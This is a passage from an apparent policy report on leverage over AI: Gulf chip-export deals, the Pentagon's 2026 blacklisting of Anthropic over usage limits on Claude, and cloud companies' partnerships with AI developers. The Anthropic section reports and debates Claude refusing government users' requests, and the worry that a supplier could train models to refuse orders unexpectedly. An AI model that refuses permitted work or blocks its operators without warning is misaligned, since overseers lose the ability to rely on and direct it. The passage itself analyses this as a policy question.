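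The caps were crude, but a middle-tier government could at least read what it had to do and what it would get. In separate negotiations, Washington can ask each government for whatever it can most easily give, without anyone else knowing the terms. This gives American officials more leverage but reduces trust somewhat. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant state can gain by binding itself, and by that reasoning something like the published caps would be better.

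### The Gulf agreements

On the day the rule would have taken effect, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for an AI campus that will use 5 gigawatts of power, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus, and American companies help to run it. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners in the first data centre.

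The two governments also agreed on a framework for cooperation. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) promises that the campus will meet "robust US security standards" and mentions an Emirati programme to invest in digital infrastructure. The Emirates had separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, more than twice their annual GDP. Saudi Arabia reached its own agreement on AI six months later. Its buyer is Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

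| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | G42, controlled by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon | Humain |
| Early plans | Up to 500,000 chips a year, as reported | "Several hundred thousand" chips |
| Approved in November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| Reported to have arrived by August 2026 | A first batch | Some |
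| Permission at the end of 2026 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | A licence that Washington can revoke |
| Remaining Chinese ties | Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operate there | Huawei Cloud has operated there since 2023 |

The 500,000 chips would have been ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap, and each would have been faster than the chips the cap was based on. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that an earlier proposal was for 100,000, and that some officials thought Washington had raised the number without asking for better security. The plan covered American companies building in the Emirates as well as G42, so it can't be compared directly with G42's approval for 35,000. Still, the approvals came half a year after the ceremony and were much smaller than the announced plans. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip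 Exports* presented the approvals as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance".

Both countries reportedly had to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar spent on it in the United States. The investor owns the American half too, so Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* overstates the burden when it suggests that such a condition would double the cost of a data centre. If a fund must put $10 billion into American data centres that return 6 per cent a year, when it could have earned 8 per cent elsewhere, the condition costs it $200 million a year, which is substantial but far less than another $10 billion. The condition may cost nothing for a fund that wanted to invest in American AI anyway.

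The matching investment also benefits Washington in two ways. It builds capacity on American soil, where the US government has full legal authority over it, and it gives the Emirati owners a reason to stay on good terms with the United States. Core42, G42's cloud business, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another in Minneapolis.

### A reward with an expiry date

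In July 2026 the United States gave the Emirates much more access to advanced AI chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government, G42 and Core42 import the chips without a licence. It also exempts eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. Other Emirati buyers still need a licence, although the bureau says it will look favourably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund.

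The Emirates had earned this largely by fighting. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, says they carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran alongside the United States and intercepted hundreds of missiles. They had first lobbied against the war, but changed course after Iran attacked them in retaliation. Emirati officials then asked the White House directly for better access to technology.

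*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that Washington gave away control over compute for very little. It finds no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The military help was valuable, but it came before the reward. Once a government has rewarded past help, it can use that reward to get future help only if it can take the reward back.

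G42's and Core42's permission expires on 6 April 2027, and they must apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then. The bureau has not explained what becoming an American company means. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to American owners. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control lawyers had never seen such a condition, and calls it a threat hanging over G42. G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties and will follow the rules.

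But people familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become a mostly American-owned company. If so, the deadline may only require them to do what they had already indicated. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring the company.

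The July rule also removed the conditions attached to earlier export licences, including limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. The November rule on rented computing power seems to have restored some of those limits, because the bureau had already said that G42's approval did not override restrictions on how chips are used. G42 would need permission to rent a Chinese company more computing power than the November rule's threshold. That rule does less to protect an American model stored in Abu Dhabi from theft, the other danger that Leber and colleagues emphasise.

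It is also unclear whose interests the agreement served. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The president later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with Trump's family or the company. The payments don't prove that anyone bought the policy, and the war could also explain its timing. But they make the official reasons harder to trust, particularly since the terms were negotiated in private.

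### Offers to everyone else

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department considered turning the Gulf terms into a general system. Its draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips. It would have required buyers of larger quantities to disclose how they used the chips and let American officials inspect the site. Anyone installing 200,000 or more in one country would have needed security assurances between governments and an investment in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft in March.

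The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, relies more on encouragement. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government uses finance and diplomacy to support the packages it selects. A country that buys a whole package gets a working system quickly, but may find individual parts harder to replace, even the models, which are otherwise easy to switch.

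*U.S. AI Statecraft*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the programme's founding order as part of a strategy based on guardrails and enforceable oversight. The Emirati rule of July 2026 fits poorly with that strategy because it removed much of the oversight that licences had provided. CSET also found that four projects in the Gulf differed greatly in how much operational control the American side kept.

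The State Department launched Pax Silica, a different kind of arrangement, in December 2025 as a declaration among friendly countries on securing the supply of minerals, chips and computing power. Japan, South Korea and Israel were early members, and the Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026. The declaration does not entitle members to any chips. It matters more for its membership, because several members have things that the United States needs and might otherwise bargain over separately.

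China can make only part of a competing offer. Its companies publish capable open models, which anyone can download and run, and Huawei sells cloud services and AI chips. But Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* argued in 2025 that China could export far fewer chips than the United States. Huawei's output has since grown, but Chinese companies want those chips too.

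American policy helps keep this alternative weak. Controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can make. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that on the day Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend processors "risks violating" American export regulations. Even if Huawei had plenty to sell, a data-centre owner in a third country would have to weigh that risk before buying.

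### What importing countries have to bargain with

The Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy, all valuable to American cloud companies, which face long waits for electricity at home. Abu Dhabi can cut off the electricity to an American company's data centre or seize the building. It would face serious consequences, but the company cannot move a gigawatt of equipment out of the country.

War has made the Gulf a less attractive place to build data centres. In March 2026 strikes hit two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, and by September the company said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the affected zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because the site helped American military intelligence. Developers still have 2.2 gigawatts of capacity under construction across the Middle East, compared with about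 1 gigawatt in use. Whether or not the fighting stops that growth, it means the Gulf must offer investors more.

A large market gives a country less bargaining power while chips are scarce. If Brazil refuses Nvidia's terms, Nvidia can sell the same chips to another buyer. A large market gives more bargaining power over models and software, because a developer can supply them to one more country at little extra cost, so nearly all the revenue it loses when that country refuses is lost profit.

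ASML is the strongest asset of any middle power, but the Netherlands would find it hard to use against Washington. Refusing to supply ASML's customers in Taiwan and South Korea would hurt those countries first, and the machines already in their factories would keep running for some time. The United States also claims authority over ASML's products because they contain American technology, and the Netherlands relies on American military protection.

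Several middle powers acting together would be in a better position. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan refused to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and memory to China unless all four received secure access to American models, Washington could not easily replace any of them. These smaller countries would be making the kind of joint threat described in Clayton and colleagues' model. But each would be tempted to accept a better private deal, and the United States currently organises the main group such countries belong to.

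### Dependent customers

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier models will become dependent customers of those that have them. A hospital system or a tax office that relies on a foreign model cannot easily do without it. On this view, buying chips and building data centres may not help much, because a country can host thousands of processors and still need permission to use the best model on them.

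However, a country may be able to change suppliers. Several American companies compete to sell models, and open models remain available even if their developer later wants to withdraw them. The Emirates released their own open model, K2 Think, in September 2025, though its developers built it on a model from China's Alibaba. Leber and colleagues interpret MGX's investment in a Paris data centre for the French developer Mistral as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside the American and Chinese systems.

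A supplier's leverage depends on how much better its model is than the best replacement. Suppose access to the best American model is worth 100 a year to a country, and a free open model would be worth 80. The country would do better to leave if the supplier demanded more than 20. If the open model is worth only 50, that limit rises to 50. Leicht's worry becomes more serious if the leading models pull further ahead, or if developers stop publishing open ones.

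Competition between American companies is less help against the American government, which can restrict all of them at once. An open model does protect against that, but it still needs chips to run on, and AMD's and Qualcomm's processors need the same American approvals as Nvidia's. A country may therefore have many possible suppliers of models while, in practice, the American government decides how much computing power it gets. Data centres already stocked with chips reduce this problem for a few years, but their owners have more to lose when the chips need replacing.

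### When an offer becomes a threat

The agreements are an offer compared with early 2025, when the Emirates needed a licence for each large shipment and often waited months for it, because Abu Dhabi could have refused and been no worse off. They are also an offer by the moral baseline, because Abu Dhabi had no right to American chips. The Diffusion Rule is harder to judge, because it capped purchases by, for example, Polish and Swiss companies that had been buying chips freely, and then promised to raise the cap for those who met American conditions.

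Washington can demand more from an investor once a data centre has been built, which economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose an investor spends 100 on buildings and power supplies designed for American chips. The site will be worth 160 if the chips keep coming and 40 if they don't. Before construction, the investor can refuse and keep its 100, so it will reject any demand that costs it more than 60. After construction, refusing leaves it with 40, so it would accept a demand that cost up to 120, twice as much as before. The investor could then end up with 40 for its original 100.

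A new demand made at that point would usually be a threat, since the investor built the site expecting supplies to continue. It is less clear whether the April 2027 deadline is a threat, because G42 has known about it since it got its permission. A customer has no complaint when a free trial ends if the company always said that it would. But the bureau never defined the condition, so G42 could hardly plan for it, and officials can decide what it means after the money is spent. If they insisted on a majority sale that Abu Dhabi had not promised, the condition would work as a threat even though it had been in the rule from the start.

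A data centre would keep running if chip deliveries were cut off. If its chips last five years and it replaces a fifth of them each year, it would still have four-fifths of its capacity a year later. But an American company that runs the site, or a developer that supplies the models, could leave much sooner. Washington's power over chips already delivered is also open to dispute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), before the November rule the bureau had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

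The alternatives are much less reasonable for G42 than for the Emirati state. G42 could not replace Nvidia in time to keep to its plans, partly because American controls hold back the only large competitor outside American control. By Zimmerman's account, this makes pressure on G42 easier to call coercive. The state has oil revenue, can invest in AI companies abroad, and could accept a smaller AI industry at home, even if it lost prestige.

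Washington has a right to demand that its chips not reach a hostile army, and inspections serve that purpose. Requiring investment in American data centres has little to do with where the Gulf's chips go. That requirement is ordinary commercial bargaining if both sides are free to refuse, but it is much harder to defend as a condition of keeping a finished data centre supplied. Requiring a national company to become American is a still larger demand. American ownership would give Washington better oversight, but inspections and limits on particular customers might achieve much of that without a sale.

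The people harmed or put at risk by these deals had little part in negotiating them. Emirati and Saudi citizens cannot vote out the rulers who committed their countries' wealth, and customers of the damaged data centres lost services and records in a war they had not chosen. Americans carry some of the risk if chips or models are stolen, but they and their elected representatives learned about much of what was agreed only afterwards.

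Power has become more concentrated on both sides of the agreements. The US commerce secretary decides which other companies in the Emirates qualify, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Emirati president's brother controls the main company that benefits. The Emirati embassy expects the campus to let American cloud companies serve "nearly half of the global population". Customers in Africa or South Asia who come to rely on it would depend on the goodwill of both governments, though they were not party to the agreement.

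## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government used its control over chips to set terms for buyers in the Gulf. In early 2026 it also tried to set terms for an American supplier, the AI developer Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on military use. The government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Claude, declaring the company a risk to national security and telling military contractors to stop doing business with it. Two federal courts have since ruled on these measures and reached different conclusions.

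### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts, and most of those that follow, come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin describes them there as largely undisputed.

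In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A supplier is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough, but Congress normally decides whether the law is adequate.

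Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

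A supplier that dislikes a customer's terms can usually walk away, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The first threat would have made leaving very expensive, and the second would have made it impossible. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

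Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a likely saboteur. They make sense together if Hegseth wanted to get the clause signed. He would then have chosen both because they made refusal worse for Anthropic, which is one of Nozick's conditions for coercion. The government never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it can force a developer to remove such limits.

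Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that needed time to replace it six months. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here".

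### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made the designation under two laws. Congress requires challenges to designations under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. *Two Courts, Two Postures*, published by the legal news service Mondaq, explains that Anthropic took its other claims to the district court in California.

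| Measure | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's order on contractors | Military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under the older defence statute | Anthropic excluded from supplying national security systems | Lin set it aside |
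| Designation under the 2018 act | Pentagon to remove Claude, and contractors to stop using it in defence work | D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by blacklisting it without notice or a chance to respond. Lin thought a response would have mattered because the memo was wrong about a central fact. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it.

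Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the older statute. That statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and arguing openly over a contract does neither. Hegseth had not explained to Congress, as the law required, why milder measures would not work, and the wrong official had assessed the risk. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

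On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for it. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which the majority considered manipulation even if the company has good motives. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas calling such manipulation a "certainty". The restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply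 Chain Risk Designation*.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. In the majority's view, Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards, and any earlier procedural failings were harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology is a job for the president and the secretary.

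Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, also a Republican appointee, dissented. She wrote that Congress passed the act to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She argued that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

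### Where the courts really disagree

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* on myMotherLode. The different wording of the two statutes explains how Anthropic could fall under one and not the other, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech and due process, since both applied the same Constitution.

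Lin and the D.C. Circuit reached different conclusions partly because they were judging different measures. Lin's case involved a president's post about an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" and an order that reached far beyond defence work, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion. But the same official made both designations in the same week, over the same dispute, and the evidence about his motives is mixed. On 24 February Hegseth said that he would act if Anthropic refused the clause, which supports the majority. In a memo a week later, Michael counted the company's public statements against it, which supports Lin. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism, so its timing does not show which of the two prompted the designations.

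The facts behind the majority's fear look weaker in Lin's order. One refusal was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor. Before any of the measures, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

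The Pentagon could still worry that Anthropic might train its next model to refuse more requests. The government relied increasingly on this argument after it stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, so the risk depends on how much those tests would miss. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

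### Three kinds of pressure

The US government disliked Anthropic's terms, so it refused to buy the company's product, kept the product out of work done on the government's behalf, and pressed other companies to cut all ties with Anthropic.

Refusing to buy is the easiest measure to defend. The Pentagon had no duty to sign a new agreement, Anthropic had plenty of other customers, and a buyer may decide what it needs. The main harm to others is that military staff lose a tool they liked. Trump's order is harder to defend because it also covered agencies that have no use for autonomous weapons, such as the one that regulates housing finance. Cutting off Anthropic's business with those agencies did nothing to solve the Pentagon's problem, but it made refusing the Pentagon more expensive for the company. Lin also held that a company has a right to be considered for government contracts on the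 same basis as everyone else, so a permanent ban takes away that right as well as the sales.

The Pentagon also barred contractors from using Claude in defence work. Buyers normally control what goes into the products they buy, and a ban on Anthropic as a direct supplier would achieve little if another company's software included Claude. Anthropic could still sell to the same contractors for their civilian work. The Pentagon's right to go this far depends on whether the risk was real and whether milder steps would have dealt with it. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules already covered subcontractors, whereas the D.C. Circuit deferred to Hegseth. Contractors had to find Claude in their products and replace it, and the ban harms Anthropic's reputation because it came with a label that suggests sabotage.

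Hegseth's post telling contractors to end all business with Anthropic was coercive by nearly any account. Before it, an aircraft manufacturer could use Claude to write marketing material without the Pentagon having any say. The order would have made the manufacturer choose between Claude and its military contracts. Read literally, it also covered Anthropic's suppliers, so a cloud company that served the Pentagon would have had to stop selling Anthropic computing power. The order resembles the siege in Joy Gordon's argument about sanctions because it would have stopped outsiders from trading with the target. The government conceded that no statute allowed the order. Its lawyers asked Lin not to take the post literally, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

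Under Nozick's definition, Anthropic was not coerced, since it refused, but some companies that used Claude did give in. Before Lin blocked the measures, defence contractors were reviewing their use of Claude, and many were trying to end it. A partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

### Usage terms as leverage over a government

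Anthropic's restrictions can also be seen as pressure on the Pentagon. The military had put Claude into classified systems and gave itself 180 days to remove it. A supplier in that position could ask for new terms in the middle of a war. Even without making a threat, it could train its next model to refuse certain orders, and officers might find out only when they gave one. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In an emergency, a commander would then need a company executive's approval to use a weapon.

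Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. The company's two limits concern privacy and safety, which many people care about, but another developer might refuse to help defend a particular ally or enforce a law it disliked. If the few companies that make frontier models all adopted the same terms, the government could not go elsewhere, and the companies' policies would have much the same effect as a law nobody had voted for. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, says that a company may decline the government's business, but he objects to one that becomes essential to the military and then "reserves control over lawful military uses".

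This worry about the future is serious, but it fits the 2026 dispute less well. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" to choose from, so by his own account it had good alternatives. The two limits had been in the military's terms from the beginning, so the Pentagon was the side asking for a change. Anthropic wasn't threatening to withdraw Claude and could not have switched off the copies already installed.

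The Pentagon may have needed Claude more than Hegseth admitted. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the company was offering for cyber defence. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun to deploy it. The department probably would not have returned to a supplier it had blacklisted if it had an equally good replacement.

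The Pentagon could have reduced its dependence in less drastic ways. It could keep a second developer's model ready on the same systems, require notice of any new restriction, and make suppliers promise to continue service for a fixed period after a contract ends. The last two would prevent the sudden wartime demand that the Pentagon says it fears. These measures would not settle who decides what counts as acceptable surveillance. The government's lawyers would decide under "all lawful uses", by interpreting existing law, while Anthropic would decide under its own terms. Congress could settle the question by passing a law about the uses themselves.

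### What other developers accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. His description is not neutral, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer.

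A developer can accept the clause, which sets out what the customer may do, and still have a model that refuses some requests because of its training and filters. But if training a model to refuse tasks is "manipulation" under the 2018 act, the act could apply in the same way to any AI developer that sells to the Pentagon. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that milder measures would not be enough. Since the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to Hegseth on such findings, the ruling gives one official considerable power over which developers may supply the military.

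Some people at competing companies saw this danger. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers had more to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. A law-firm article published on Mondaq in the summer reported that competitors were quickly offering their models for defence and classified work.

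### How well the courts protected Anthropic

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the first designation on 26 March, and her injunction took effect a week later. Although this was fast for a court, the broadest measures had been in force for nearly five weeks. In that time, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about their association with it, and some agencies cut off access to Claude. Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, six months after the two orders.

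Anthropic never got relief from the second designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since it can't recover lost sales from the government even if it wins. By the time they ruled in September, the 180 days for removing Claude had passed.

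Anthropic's losses are hard to estimate. The government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring and its valuation rose. Lin answered that her injunction was protecting the company at the time. Contractors also lost money rebuilding their tools without Claude and then working out, after each ruling, where they could use it again.

The courts blocked the measure with the weakest legal basis, Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the economy. Access to that wider market probably mattered more to the company than any Pentagon contract. The courts did not protect Anthropic from exclusion from defence work, where the government could cite a statute and an ongoing war. A smaller company might not have won even this partial protection. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits at once and go without the Pentagon's money while it waited, but a start-up with one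 large government customer would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, *Lawfare*).

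## Investors, cloud companies and chip suppliers as powers over AI developers

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but it would find it much harder to do without Amazon and Google. Both companies own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell Claude to their cloud customers and develop competing models. OpenAI has a similar history with Microsoft. Such partners rarely need to threaten a developer, because the developer gave them most of their powers when it needed their money.

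### What the partnership contracts contain

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition agencies, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. To protect business secrets, the staff often did not identify which partnership a contract term came from.

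The cloud companies own part of the AI developers they partner with or have a right to part of the developers' profits. Several also take a share of a developer's revenue, reportedly including revenue from direct sales of its models. A developer may therefore owe its partner money even when a customer doesn't use that partner's cloud.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but investors can influence a developer in other ways. At least one cloud company could have its executives advise the developer it had invested in, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Earlier, one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

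Some contracts also limit whom a developer can deal with and how it can release its models. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use only Microsoft's cloud. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before the model appeared on its partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better model for its direct customers.

The developers also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, an arrangement FTC staff call circular spending. In 2023 Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends it all on computing that costs the cloud company $2 billion to provide. The cloud company has then spent a net $2 billion and holds $4 billion of shares. But if other customers would have paid $4 billion for the same computing, it has given up the full $4 billion.

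The second case may have been closer to the truth in 2023, when AI chips were scarce. One cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. The partnerships may have made it harder for developers outside them to get chips. The investor's own risk was limited. One cloud company noted that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

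Cloud companies also learn a lot about the AI developers they partner with, much as a state learns from a financial network on its territory. One saw its partner's weekly revenue figures. Another valued its partnership for showing, years ahead, what computing AI would need. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and at least one saw the partnership as a temporary measure until its own model could compete. A developer in that position loses leverage over time as its partner comes to need it less.

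The staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal, and the companies' documents stop in September 2024.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no vote on that board. By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him unless the directors resigned. The employees' letter said Microsoft had assured them all of jobs.

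Microsoft's offer gave the employees a much better alternative to staying at OpenAI. Staff who quit would normally have had to look for work separately and leave their research behind, but at Microsoft they could have continued it together, because Microsoft owned the machines and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The board risked being left with almost no staff. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

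Microsoft's offer was probably not the only cause. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the directors never explained their decision to the staff's satisfaction. The board had to decide without knowing how many people would really move to Microsoft, and nobody ever found out.

OpenAI had put a non-profit board in charge so that investors' interests could not override its mission, but the board proved unable to dismiss the chief executive against the wishes of the staff and the largest investor. This outcome weakened a check on power, even though offering someone a job is not coercion and employees have a right to resign.

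OpenAI's contract also protected it by limiting Microsoft's licence to technology developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. The clause gave OpenAI a possible way out of the partnership, but Microsoft could have disputed the board's decision in court while OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's data centres.

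In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company with ordinary shares. It needed Microsoft's consent, because Microsoft would have to exchange its existing rights, including a share of profits capped at $92 billion, for equity. OpenAI also had less time to reach a deal than Microsoft did, since SoftBank could withhold at least $10 billion if the change was not complete by the end of the year.

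Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement in October 2025 that gave Microsoft a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI, then worth some $135 billion. They changed their terms again in April 2026. The table is based on the two companies' announcements.

| Term | Until 2025 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI buys computing | Microsoft only, then Microsoft had first refusal | Anywhere, with a further $250 billion promised to Microsoft | Anywhere, with Microsoft as main cloud partner |
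| Where OpenAI sells access to its models for developers | Directly and through Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft's cloud only, until AGI | Any cloud, usually Microsoft's first |
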